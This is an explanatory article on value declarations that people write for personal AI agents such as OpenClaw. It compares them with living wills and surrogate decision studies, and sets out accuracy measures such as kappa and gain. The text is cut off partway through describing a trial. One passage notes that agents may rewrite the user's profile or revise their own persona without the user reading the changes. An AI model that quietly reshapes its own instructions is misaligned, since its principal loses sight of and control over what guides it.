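# Written value declarations as instructions for personal AI agents

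## What a written value declaration is

A value declaration is a text in which a person sets out, in advance, how an AI agent should decide on their behalf. For example, a freelance translator gives an agent access to her mail, calendar and payment card, and writes one page about how she wants it to decide. She would rather earn less than work on weekday evenings, because her children are home then. She pays more for things she can repair, and she takes the train if the journey lasts under six hours. She is honest with clients about delays but keeps any illness behind them private. Two weeks later, a client she has been trying to win for a year offers her a well-paid job with three evening calls and wants an answer by noon. Her page does not cover this offer, so the agent has to decide whether to accept, decline, propose other hours or interrupt her.

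The translator is the *principal*, the person an agent acts for. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions for a principal, such as buying, booking, writing or negotiating. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots. A chatbot that misunderstands its user usually gives a bad reply at worst, but an agent that makes the same mistake can open private files, use up an allowance or permanently delete work. A *value declaration* is a text that tells the agent how to decide, and that the principal wrote or approved before the decision came up. A profile that the agent compiled from the translator's old mail does not count until she has read and accepted it. A request for short answers in British English may be in the same file, but it does not help the agent decide how to handle the client's offer.

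*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a personalised agent as a policy π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *p*ᵤ). At each step *t*, the policy selects an action *a* given the state *s* of the outside world, the agent's accumulated context *h*, and a representation *p* of what the user *u* prefers. A value declaration is one way to supply *p*. The survey classes stated preferences as explicit and those inferred from behaviour as implicit, and describes explicit preferences as highly informative but sparse. For example, the translator's page holds four or five preferences, but a month of her mail requires hundreds of decisions. For most of them, the agent must extrapolate from the page, draw on other data about her, or fall back on whatever the model would do for anyone.

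### Where these texts live in 2026

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It came out in November 2025, and by August 2026, according to Ma and colleagues, it had more than 370,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users guide it with plain-text files in a folder called the workspace. The software loads the main files into the model's context at the start of every session, and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* states what each one is for.

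SOUL.md contains the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* reminds the agent that it has access to someone's messages, files and calendar, and tells it to keep private matters out of shared spaces. OpenClaw's guide to the file advises against filling it with a life story or a security policy. SOUL.md therefore describes the agent far more than the principal, and the translator's rule about evenings would not belong there.

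USER.md is the closer fit, though its purpose has changed. In spring 2026, OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* still described it as a note on who the user is and how to address them. The current documentation calls it a "directive-based user model", and OpenClaw's *User model* says to write one instruction per line, each starting with an imperative such as "Always", "Never" or "Prefer". A fact like "has two children" would become "Never accept calls after 18:00 on weekdays". OpenClaw made the change because of PrefEval, a benchmark on which models followed stated preferences less and less as conversations grew longer. That result establishes the problem, but OpenClaw cites no comparison of imperatives with other wording. The new entry also leaves out the children, so the agent has no reason to weigh against the value of the new client.

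AGENTS.md contains the operating rules. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent do anything the user requested without asking first, including sending messages in the user's name, but requires it to ask before taking public or outbound actions the user did not request. Users can add what OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes as permanent operating authority for a defined programme of work, with a scope, triggers, approval points and escalation rules. One sample order has the agent alert its owner immediately to any single transaction above $500. These rules define what the agent may do. If the translator has told the agent to answer her clients, it may politely accept or politely refuse, and only her values give it a basis for choosing between the two.

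OpenClaw limits USER.md to 4,000 characters, roughly 650 English words. Other files are limited to 20,000 characters each by default and 60,000 together, and the software cuts off any text over the limit. Subagents, the helper sessions that take on parts of a task for the main agent, never receive a personal USER.md, so a value stated only there may not affect their work. Written instructions also don't block any action by themselves. OpenClaw describes even the section on tools as guidance that does not control which tools are available. If a file forbids purchases over $200, the agent can still use the payment card to make one.

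It is less clear who writes these files than their names suggest. The AGENTS.md template lists updating USER.md as something the agent may do without asking, and the SOUL.md template invites the agent to revise its own persona if it tells the user. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, written for a different agent with the same file names, describes USER.md as a file about the user that the agent maintains. After a few months, a principal may have a detailed declaration that she has never read. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), which ran thirteen OpenClaw agents and varied one file at a time, gave no agent write access to SOUL.md, to prevent personality drift. A principal can restrict USER.md in the same way. She can also keep the workspace under version control, as OpenClaw recommends, and review the changes.

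Most people who write to an AI system about themselves use a simpler form, the custom instructions of a mainstream assistant. OpenAI applies them to every chat and, according to its *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, limits them to 1,500 characters (about 250 words) on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 (about 800 words) on the others. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes account-wide instructions and a separate set for each project. The companies mostly ask for background and style. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) asks what the assistant should know about the user and how it should respond, and Mistral AI's *Set custom instructions* suggests a role, a domain and a preferred output style. People seem to write accordingly. Doug Belshaw, who works on digital literacy, has published a template containing a short biography, areas of focus, technical abilities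 and a preference for direct British English. An agent that read it could write to Belshaw's clients in a suitable voice but would still know little about which clients to turn down.

Users appear to care about different things once an agent is acting for them. Ma and colleagues analysed 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about using OpenClaw and recorded which value each post raised and which part of the system it concerned. Relative to how often each part came up, values were concentrated on the conditions of a run: what it cost, what the agent could reach, what it recorded and when it had to ask. Output quality did not stand out in this way. Reddit posters are a self-selected group, and a language model did most of the coding, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. Still, the pattern suggests that a page devoted to tone and biography leaves out much of what its author will later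 care about.

### The medical precedent

Doctors and lawyers have worked on a similar problem for more than half a century. *Due Process of Euthanasia* (Kutner, 1969) proposed the living will, a document in which a person states wishes about treatment before becoming unable to express them. A living will is a type of *advance directive*, a document in which a patient states wishes about future care, names a decision-maker, or both. More specifically, it is an *instructional directive*, which gives instructions for described situations. A *surrogate* makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. A patient can appoint one through a durable power of attorney, a legal document that stays in force after the patient loses the capacity to decide.

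*The Values History* (Doukas and McCullough, 1991) found weaknesses in both living wills and the appointment of a surrogate. Living wills, by then valid in 41 American states and the District of Columbia, used language so general that readers had to guess which procedures the patient had refused. A phrase such as "heroic means" could cover a ventilator, a course of antibiotics or both. An appointed surrogate can respond to the situation as it stands but may not know what the patient wants, and the paper cites evidence that patients and surrogates had not always discussed it.

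Their remedy was the *values history*, a document that records a patient's general values alongside specific instructions. The patient first chooses between length and quality of life and marks which other values matter, such as dignity or comfort. The patient then gives directives on treatments such as resuscitation, ventilators, feeding tubes and dialysis. For most of these, the patient can accept the treatment, refuse it, or allow a trial that ends after a fixed time or when the physician sees no benefit. The patient explains each directive in terms of the values already marked, so that physician and patient can discover contradictions while the patient can still resolve them. The patient may also name people who must *not* decide. Doukas and McCullough expected the whole process to take up to five visits or a year, much more effort than people spend filling in a box in a settings menu.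 Others took up the idea. Gibson's *Reflecting on Values* describes the National Values History Project, which began as a supplement to living wills and powers of attorney and helped people record their wishes for a future surrogate.

Surrogates follow a standard called *substituted judgment*. *Substituted Judgment*, from Washington University in St. Louis, defines it as a decision based on what the surrogate has reason to think the patient would have chosen in the present circumstances, given the patient's preferences, goals and values. Surrogates set aside their own views of the best treatment. If there is too little evidence about the patient, the American consensus is to decide according to the patient's best interests, as the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995) reports.

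Substituted judgment also fairly describes what the translator wants from her agent at noon. But evidence from medicine gives little reason to expect that a written text will be enough. Dresser told the President's Council on Bioethics in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients* that relatively few patients have directives, that most directives only name a decision-maker, and that those with instructions are usually too general to guide treatment decisions.

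### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The living will and the translator's page are both written before the situation they address, and someone else reads them when it arrives. The choice depends on what the writer cares about, so expertise alone cannot settle it. A cardiologist cannot look up whether a patient would trade a year of life for clarity of mind, just as a model cannot look up how much the translator values an evening at home. Vague wording therefore causes the same problem in both documents. "Within reason" in an instruction about prices leaves the reader to guess what the writer meant, as "heroic means" does in a living will.

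The comparison with a living will is imperfect because the translator is usually reachable. A living will of the kind Doukas and McCullough describe takes effect only when the patient has no reasonable hope of recovery and cannot take part in the decision. The American Medical Association holds that an advance directive never takes precedence over the present wishes of a patient who has the capacity to decide. The translator still has that capacity, so she can write less than a living will would need, leaving hard cases open and telling the agent to ask her. But each question takes some of the attention she hoped to save, and she may be unavailable when the agent asks. Her page is also in force every day, with no clear moment for someone to check it. The American Medical Association tells physicians to establish before treatment whether a directive still reflects the patient's values and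 whether the circumstances meet its conditions, but an agent makes that check only if someone has built it in.

An agent also makes more decisions, and more varied ones, than a living will covers. Doukas and McCullough could print a form because physicians know roughly which interventions a dying patient may face. Nobody can list every decision that mail, calendar and shopping will involve, so it is much harder to cover them with specific instructions. But having more decisions makes errors easier to see. A principal can review thirty of last week's decisions and count the ones she would have made differently, whereas a living will may govern a single episode.

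Many of those decisions can also be reversed, which makes an imperfect declaration safer to try. The translator can return the wrong kettle or move a meeting. In medicine, people have to plan treatment so that it can be reversed, and the time-limited trial in the values history was an attempt to do this. But she can't undo an email that reveals her illness to a client, or recover a deleted file that has no copy. A writer who relies on correcting mistakes later has to treat such actions separately.

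Mistakes are also easier to correct with an agent than with a living will. A patient whose living will has come into effect can rarely tell anyone that the doctors misread it, whereas the translator can see that the agent turned down the client, object, and rewrite the sentence that misled it. It is less clear that the agent should revise the declaration without her. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of an AI agent for planning future medical care, one participant worried about the risks of continual learning and still preferred the stability of conventional legal directives. An agent that revises the declaration after each correction may learn faster than its principal can write, but it may also make a standing rule from corrections that only reflect a bad week.

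The reader is also different, because a model reads the declaration instead of a relative. A relative has shared decades of life with the patient and can often tell what a vague sentence meant. Relatives also bring grief, their own convictions and sometimes a stake in the outcome, which is why the values history lets a patient exclude them by name. Doukas and McCullough thought that even a devoted surrogate could not be counted on to foresee the patient's response in every circumstance. A model doesn't stand to inherit anything, but it has only the translator's files and messages to go on. Where those run out, it falls back on defaults from its training that have nothing to do with her. People also don't necessarily trust an agent whose choices match their own. One participant in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* agreed with the agent in three of five medical scenarios and still trusted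 only the doctor, while others objected that the agent lacked empathy. That objection carries less weight when the agent is choosing a kettle or managing a calendar. The translator can also test a model more than any relative would tolerate, by giving it the client's offer fifty times, with and without her page, before a real client writes.

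## Measuring whether a declaration tracks what its author wants

Suppose the translator runs that test, and the agent turns the client down in 45 of the 50 runs with her page. This shows her that the agent is consistent, but to learn whether it is right, she needs to answer the same offer herself before she sees what the agent did. *Tracking* is the degree to which decisions made from a declaration match what the principal would choose when the decision arises. Medical researchers have measured something similar in patients and their surrogates for decades.

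### The standard test

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe the design that most of these studies use. Patients who can still make decisions read scenarios in which they no longer can, and choose whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or resuscitation. Each surrogate independently predicts the patient's choices, and the researchers count how many predictions match. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, with recovery unlikely, and the patient says whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stops. The same design can test a value declaration if the principal answers the scenarios and an agent that has read the declaration predicts those answers.

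The same group's systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), covered 16 studies with 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates picked by the patient did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* (Bravo, Arcand and colleagues, 2012) gives the review's 95% confidence interval as 63% to 72%, and reports that accuracy was 79% for scenarios set in the patient's current health but 58% for scenarios involving dementia. Surrogates were therefore less accurate in a condition where patients are likely to need them. If agents follow the same pattern, a test made up of the translator's ordinary weeks will overstate how well her page tracks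 what she wants, so she should include some offers unlike any she has had.

Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define agreement and question surrogates differently. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles and found no shared definition of agreement between patient and surrogate. Reported accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Both extremes came from one trial with only 14 pairs, in which every surrogate who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which accuracy rose when scenarios were more extreme, when surrogates had to pick an answer, and when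 researchers explicitly told them to use substituted judgment.

The scoring rule can change how accurate predictions appear. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over to predict how their partner would rate the importance of 11 aspects of the end of life on a four-point scale. On average, they matched the partner's exact rating on 5.1 of the 11 aspects (46%). When the same predictions only had to fall on the correct side of the line between important and not important, the average rose to 8.6 (78%). A test of an agent therefore needs a scoring rule before it starts. If the translator would have proposed two evening calls and the agent proposed one, she has to know in advance whether that counts as a match.

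Predictors' own ratings of how well they know the person can't replace the test. More than 80% of the Swiss respondents felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81% depending on the item. Those who felt they knew were right more often, but they were still overconfident.

### Why agreement misleads

A reader can score well without knowing anything about the person. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a stroke study with the same main title as the review, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 pairs of patients and surrogates in a Michigan emergency department. None of the patients had been diagnosed with stroke. Each patient made choices in four imagined stroke scenarios. The surrogate then made the same choices separately and said how certain they were that the patient had chosen the same.

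In the second scenario, the options were a clot-dissolving drug and a procedure to remove the clot. The pairs answered as follows:

| | Patient wanted the procedure | Patient refused it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate chose the procedure | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Surrogate refused it | 17 | 172 | 189 |
| Total | 19 | 181 | 200 |

The pairs agreed in 2 + 172 = 174 cases, or 87%. But 181 of the 200 patients refused the procedure, so a stranger who predicted refusal every time would have been right in 90.5% of cases. The surrogates did slightly worse than that, even though they were predicting for their own relatives. They identified two of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure.

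*Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

*p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if the surrogates kept their overall proportions of yes and no but gave their answers at random. Both members of a pair would then choose the procedure with probability (11/200) × (19/200) = 0.005, and both would refuse it with probability (189/200) × (181/200) = 0.855, for a total of 0.860. Kappa is therefore (0.870 − 0.860) / (1 − 0.860), or about 0.07. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these surrogates did barely better than chance.

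The other three scenarios show the same weakness:

| Choice | Pairs that agreed | Always predicting the patients' most common answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or clot removal | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Drug or an adaptive clinical trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

Bryant and colleagues nevertheless concluded that surrogates accurately predict preferences for standard stroke treatment. They attributed the low kappas to the "kappa paradox", in which kappa falls towards zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer, however often the pairs agree. They preferred another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.87 for the second scenario. When answers are lopsided, AC1 is calculated with a much lower estimate of chance agreement than kappa (about 0.14 in this scenario, compared with 0.86), so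 nearly all the surrogates' agreement on the popular answer counts towards the score.

The right statistic depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know how often its patients would get the treatment they chose can use the 87% directly. Testing whether surrogates knew their own relatives' wishes requires a measure such as kappa, which corrects for agreement they could reach by guessing the most common answer. This distinction also explains the remark in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. The review's 68% is well above a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, but the stroke surrogates were close to chance when measured by kappa.

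The comparison with the most common answer is open to a fair objection, because nobody knows that answer until the patients have given it. Shalowitz and colleagues avoided this problem by building a rule from separate surveys of the American public. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. This rule about Americans in general did as well as surrogates who had known the patient for years: on the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, as the surrogates scored ten points above their average in the whole review.

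### Gain

*Gain* is a reader's accuracy with the declaration minus the same reader's accuracy without it. Unlike raw accuracy, it excludes what the model already knew. Suppose the translator's agent decides as she would in 90% of test cases with her page and 88% without it, while a second principal's agent decides as he would in 70% with his page and 50% without. The translator's agent is the better one to leave alone with a mailbox, but her page added only two percentage points, compared with twenty for his. Her cases may have been ones in which most people want the same thing, such as replying to a client within the day.

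Gain is also a better guide to what to edit. If accuracy is low but gain is high, the text is helping, and its author could extend it to more situations. If both are low, adding more text of the same kind is unlikely to help.

Gain is awkward to measure in people because a surrogate who has read a directive cannot forget it, so researchers have to compare different groups. A trial by Barrio-Cantalejo and colleagues, summarised by Bravo and colleagues, divided 171 pairs of patients and surrogates into three groups. Surrogates who attended two sessions with a nurse and the patient predicted 84.5% of answers correctly. The other two groups scored 50% and 58%, and one of them had the patient's completed directive to work from, so the form alone made a difference of at most about eight points. Other trials found smaller effects, and a larger experiment by Ditto and colleagues found no benefit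 from directives, even with discussion. Bravo and colleagues planned to test 240 pairs before their own programme of discussions, at its end and six months later. A control group would attend workshops on healthy living, to separate the effect of the discussions from that of taking the same test again.

A model can read the same case twice, with and without the declaration, and carry nothing over between the two sessions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared several descriptions of the same 1,052 American adults. In the study's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 read each description and predicted the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. Always giving the sample's most common answer to each question was right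 59.3% of the time. The model was right 60.4% of the time when it had only demographic data, such as age, race and party.

When the description was a short paragraph that participants wrote about their own background and personality, the model scored 59.7%, slightly lower than with demographics alone. On political questions, its accuracy was 59% and its kappa was 0.07, the same as in the stroke scenario. With a two-hour interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, overall accuracy rose to 72.8%, 12.4 points higher than with demographics alone, and kappa on the political questions rose to 0.41.

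The result shows that a text can be accurate, personal and approved by its author and still not improve a model's predictions. It does not show that short declarations don't work, because the participants described who they were and had no reason to explain how they would want someone to decide for them. Their paragraphs are more like the biographies people put into custom instructions than the translator's page.

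Park and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions moved the model away from its *default lean*, the way it decides without any information about the person. With demographics alone, its answers matched those of an uninformed copy 75% of the time and those of the actual person 61%. With the interview and survey, they matched the uninformed copy 64% of the time and the person 73%. The translator can make the same comparison by running her agent without the page. If its decisions hardly change, the page can't be improving them much, however sensible they look.

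*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses a related measure to compare how much usable information different descriptions of a person contain. Models wrote short value profiles from examples of how people had rated things. These profiles kept at least 70% of the usable information in the examples and contained more than demographics did. So a short text about values can be informative, at least when a model has distilled it from the person's own judgments.

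To estimate her own gain, the translator should keep track of individual cases and not just the totals. Imagine that she answers 40 scenarios and the agent gets 26 right without her page and 31 with it. The gain is 5/40, or 12.5 points. Behind this figure, the page might have corrected seven decisions and spoiled two. The two are worth reading closely, because some sentence in her page probably misled the agent. The counts also show how uncertain the estimate is. The standard error of the gain is

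√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

where *b* is the number of decisions corrected, *c* the number spoiled and *n* the number of scenarios. Here it is about 7 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 27. With 160 scenarios in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 5 to 20. Forty scenarios are enough to find bad sentences but not to prove that a page helps.

She should also leave out of the test any scenarios she had in mind while writing. If the client's offer prompted her rule about evenings, a scenario about that offer only tests whether the agent can look up the rule. Park and colleagues checked 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for this kind of overlap and removed 27 survey questions as a result.

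### The retest ceiling

People do not always repeat their answers. When Park and colleagues asked participants the same survey questions again about two weeks later, 79.5% of the answers were the same. A declaration is for decisions that come after the test, when the principal may answer differently. The *retest ceiling* is the resulting limit on accuracy.

For choices with two options, the size of the effect is easy to derive. Let *a* be the reader's accuracy against the principal's original answers, and *s* the share of answers that the principal changes before the decision arises. A prediction can match the later wish in two ways. The reader may have been right about the original answer and the principal kept it, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *s*) of cases if the reader's errors and the principal's changes are independent. Or the reader was wrong and the principal switched, in which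 case the principal has moved to the option the reader predicted. This happens in a share (1 − *a*)*s*. Accuracy against later wishes is therefore

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*s*.

If *a* = 0.68, as in the review, and principals change a fifth of their answers, so *s* = 0.2, the formula gives 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.544 + 0.064, or about 0.61. A perfect reader, which reproduces every original answer (*a* = 1), gets 0.80, and no improvement to the declaration or the model could raise that figure.

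Rearranging the formula shows that accuracy against later wishes minus one half equals (1 − 2*s*) times (*a* − ½). With *s* = 0.2, the reader's lead over a coin toss shrinks to 60% of its original size. The gain, which is the difference in accuracy between a reader with the declaration and the same reader without it, shrinks by the same proportion, so a page that adds ten points on the day of the test adds six against the later answers. Gain can also be compared with the room for improvement. In the survey study, predictions from demographics were 60.4% accurate and participants' own consistency was 79.5%, which left 19.1 points. Using the interview and survey together raised accuracy by 12.4 points, or 65% of that room.

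The assumption of independence probably fails. People are most likely to change their minds on questions they were torn about, and a reader is also most likely to get those questions wrong. With *a* = 0.68 and *s* = 0.2, later accuracy would be 0.88 if every change fell on a question the reader had missed, and 0.48 if every change fell on one the reader had got right. The true figure is probably somewhat above the 0.61 expected under independence. With more than two options, the second term shrinks, because a principal who drops one answer may switch to another that the reader did not predict either.

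The ceiling also assumes that the first answer is the thing to predict. When the translator's answer changes, she may have changed her mind, or she may have slipped by misreading the scenario or answering when tired. Suppose her views are stable but she slips at random on 11% of two-option questions each time. She would repeat only about 80% of her answers, but a reader who knew her settled views would match 89% of them on either occasion. A declaration that captures settled values could therefore predict a principal's answers better than the principal's own earlier answers do. No reader in the survey study exceeded the participants' own consistency; the best, a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, reached 75.2%.

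Real changes of mind are harder to deal with. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that a model may predict what patients now want for a future illness but miss what they will want once they have it. It cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences. Human surrogates have the same problem. In practice, the translator can answer some of her scenarios again after two weeks. If she repeats 80% of her answers, an agent that matches 72% of them is doing better than 72% alone suggests.

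### Hypothetical answers and real choices

Critics can object that people answer scenarios at leisure, with nothing at stake, and may choose differently under real time and money pressure. An agent could then score perfectly on the scenarios and still fail to track what the principal wants. Medical researchers have no good reply to this objection because, as Shalowitz and colleagues point out, there is no way to find out what patients want while they are incapacitated. They add that the published figures may be too high, since surrogates in real cases are under stress and have more medical facts to take in.

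The survey study gives the objection some support. Its participants also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error in predicting their choices was 0.27 with either demographics or the self-written paragraph, and 0.29 with the interview and survey combined. Participants who played again two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21 on average, so the predictions could have been more accurate. The material that added 12.4 points on survey questions did not reduce the error in the games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

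But the model may be partly at fault. Its choices in the games were closer than people's to the ones that maximise earnings, and the extra information did not correct this. A model with such a strong default could fail to follow a good declaration. The games are also a narrow sample of real decisions, and they differ from most of what the translator would delegate. The results are a reason to test declarations on real choices, but they are weaker evidence that values expressed in advance have no bearing on those choices.

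Such a test is possible with an agent because the principal is still available when the decision arises. The translator can have the software pick some of her incoming requests at random, record what the agent would do and withhold it until she has made her own choice. Without random selection, she would check the decisions that look odd and miss the plausible ones that she would have made differently. If she saw a polite refusal already drafted, she might approve it without asking herself what she would have written. Running the agent on the same requests without her page then shows how much the page improves the agent's match with her real decisions.

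Unlike hypothetical scenarios, real decisions also let her see what happened afterwards. If she accepted the three evening calls and regretted it within a week, her choice at noon may be a poor standard for judging the agent. She may have written her declaration to stop herself from making that choice. She should record her later verdict separately from her original decision, so that the agent is not automatically marked wrong for disagreeing with a decision she came to regret.

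These measurements have drawbacks. The translator has to make every withheld decision herself, and she may think about a request longer than usual if she knows it is part of a test. Important decisions are also rare. In a month she may get thirty ordinary booking requests and one offer from a client she has wanted for a year, so for offers like that she will still depend mostly on scenarios.

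## Choosing between instructions, value statements and life stories

The translator can test how well her page works, but she still has to decide what kind of sentences to write. She can tell the agent what to do, explain what matters to her, or describe things that happened to her and let the agent draw conclusions. Doctors and ethicists have tried all three with patients.

### The medical formats

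The Medical Directive, which Linda and Ezekiel Emanuel published in 1989, is a grid of instructions. The patient reads about a situation, such as a coma with some chance of recovery or a persistent vegetative state, and marks whether they would want each of about a dozen treatments, from resuscitation, ventilation and major surgery to antibiotics and simple diagnostic tests. Emanuel, Stoeckle and colleagues (1991) tried the document with outpatients in *Advance Directives for Medical Care*. The directive had four situations, so a patient who completed the grid made nearly fifty decisions.

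The answers show why the grid needs more than one situation. Among adults, 56% refused minor surgery for a coma with a chance of recovery, and 80% refused it for a persistent vegetative state. At least about a quarter of the adults must have answered differently for the two situations, so a single rule about surgery while unconscious would have misstated their wishes in one of them.

Governors State University (2018) offers a shorter form, in which the patient chooses one of four treatment plans for each situation instead of deciding on every treatment. One plan is comfort care only. Another lets the surrogate decide, by weighing benefits against burdens, and the surrogate may agree to a trial of treatment. A patient can give a firm instruction for permanent unconsciousness and let the surrogate decide in a situation the patient finds hard to picture.

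Doukas and McCullough put the patient's reasons first in the Values History because they thought the Emanuels' grid gave reasons too little attention. The form lists values that patients commonly expressed in pilot tests, such as dignity and comfort, and patients can add their own. The directives that follow include some that the grid lacks, such as admission to a general ward but not to intensive care. The patient initials and dates each directive, since the decisions may be months apart.

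A disease-specific directive keeps the grid but replaces its situations with ones the patient is likely to face. In *The HIV-Specific Advance Directive*, Singer, Thiel and colleagues (1997) adapted a general living will for people with HIV. They replaced its examples of acute illness, cardiac arrest and pneumonia, with infections typical of AIDS, such as toxoplasmosis of the brain, and added information about the chances of recovery. Relias Media's *Information about HIV/AIDS health care decisions* reproduces some of the wording, which asks patients to imagine developing a potentially reversible illness while in their current health. Of 101 people who received both forms, 78 preferred the specific one, mostly because it was more relevant to them. Singer and colleagues measured how acceptable the forms were, but did not test whether either made it easier to predict a patient's wishes.

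Life-story narratives do not use the grid. The surrogate weighs the patient's experiences, relationships, past decisions and attitude to risk against each other. Bioethics Today's *My Advance Directive* shows why this appeals to people. It describes wanting to update an old directive and finding that the law firm's standard form offered a choice between aggressive care and comfort care, plus space for the names of surrogates.

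### Clarity and coverage

An instruction is easy to follow when its situation arises, because the reader only has to recognise the situation. *Respecting End-of-Life Treatment Preferences*, a guide for family doctors, says the Medical Directive is weak because situations often arise that the form did not anticipate, and because it has no place for decisions based on values. Some instructions are also too vague to use, and *Hope for the Future* gives "If I am close to death" as an example.

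A value statement applies to far more decisions than an instruction, but the reader has more to do. They have to notice which values are at stake, estimate how each option would affect them, and weigh the results. They can go wrong at any of these steps.

A simple formula shows what the writer is trading. Let *c* be the share of decisions to which a text applies, *a*₁ the reader's accuracy on those decisions with the text, and *a*₀ the accuracy on the same decisions without it. If the text has no effect elsewhere, the gain is

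*c*(*a*₁ − *a*₀).

Suppose an agent decides correctly 60% of the time without instructions or a value statement. Instructions that cover a fifth of its decisions and raise accuracy on them to 95% improve overall accuracy by 7 percentage points (0.2 × 35). A value statement that bears on four fifths of its decisions and raises accuracy on them to only 70% adds 8 points (0.8 × 10). If a more capable agent with the same 60% baseline reached 80% with that value statement, the gain would double to 16 points. It could gain little more from the instructions, because accuracy on the decisions they cover is already 95%. The benefit of a value statement therefore depends much more on the agent reading it than the benefit of instructions does.

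### One travel page in three formats

Imagine that the translator wants an agent to book her work trips. As instructions, her page might read:

> Take the train if the journey takes under six hours. Get me home by 18:00 on weekdays. Pay no more than €130 a night for a hotel. Book second class.

As a value statement:

> When I travel for work, being home for the evening with my children matters most. After that I care about the climate, then about arriving rested, then about money. I don't care about status.

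As a life story:

> Last spring I saved €40 by booking a tight connection in Cologne. I missed it and got home after my children had gone to sleep. My father travelled most weeks when I was small, and I don't want them to remember me like that. My best work trip was on a slow train to Vienna. I translated all afternoon and arrived calm.

The table shows what each version tells the agent about five bookings.

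| Options | Instructions | Value statement | Life story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-hour train or a flight, both home by 17:00 | Train | Train | Probably the train |
| Train of six and a half hours, home at 17:30, or a flight, home at 15:00 | Not covered | Train | Probably the train |
| Five-hour train, home at 20:30, or a flight, home at 17:30 | Two rules conflict | Flight | Probably the flight |
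| Eight-minute connection, home at 17:00, or a safer one, home at 17:55 | Both allowed | Safer connection, if the agent considers the risk | Safer connection |
| Hotel at the venue for €145, or one forty minutes away for €95 | Cheaper hotel | Hotel at the venue | Not covered |

The instructions settle only the first and last bookings, but in a way that ordinary software could check. The value statement points to an answer for all five, though not necessarily the right one. On the second booking, the train takes up two and a half hours of her afternoon, which she may not have thought about when she ranked the climate above rest. On the last, her ranking favours the hotel at the venue whether it costs €145 or €400, because a ranking leaves out how much of one thing she would give up for another.

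The life story is the only version that mentions a missed connection, so it is the best guide to the fourth booking. But readers could take different lessons from it. One might conclude that she should never accept a tight connection, another that she should accept one only if she would not lose the evening by missing it, and a third that she dislikes saving money on travel.

She can combine the first two formats, as Doukas and McCullough did, by attaching a reason to each instruction: "Take the train if the journey takes under six hours, for the climate's sake, unless I would miss an evening with my children." This resolves the conflict in the third booking and gives the agent a reason to work from in the second, which the six-hour rule doesn't cover. The sentence is about 125 characters long, so roughly thirty like it would fit into OpenClaw's USER.md.

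### A trial of two formats

The travel page shows which decisions a text could settle in principle, but not whether people predict someone's decisions better after reading one. The most direct evidence on that question comes from Ditto and colleagues' *Advance directives as acts of communication* (2001). They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates the patients had chosen. Of the surrogates, 62% were spouses and 29% were children.

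The researchers assigned the pairs at random to five groups. In the control group, surrogates predicted the patient's wishes without seeing a directive. In the other four, they first read a directive that the patient had completed:

- a scenario-based directive, without discussing it
- a scenario-based directive, which they discussed with the patient
- a value-based directive, without discussing it
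- a value-based directive, which they discussed with the patient

All the surrogates then predicted the patient's preferences about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios.

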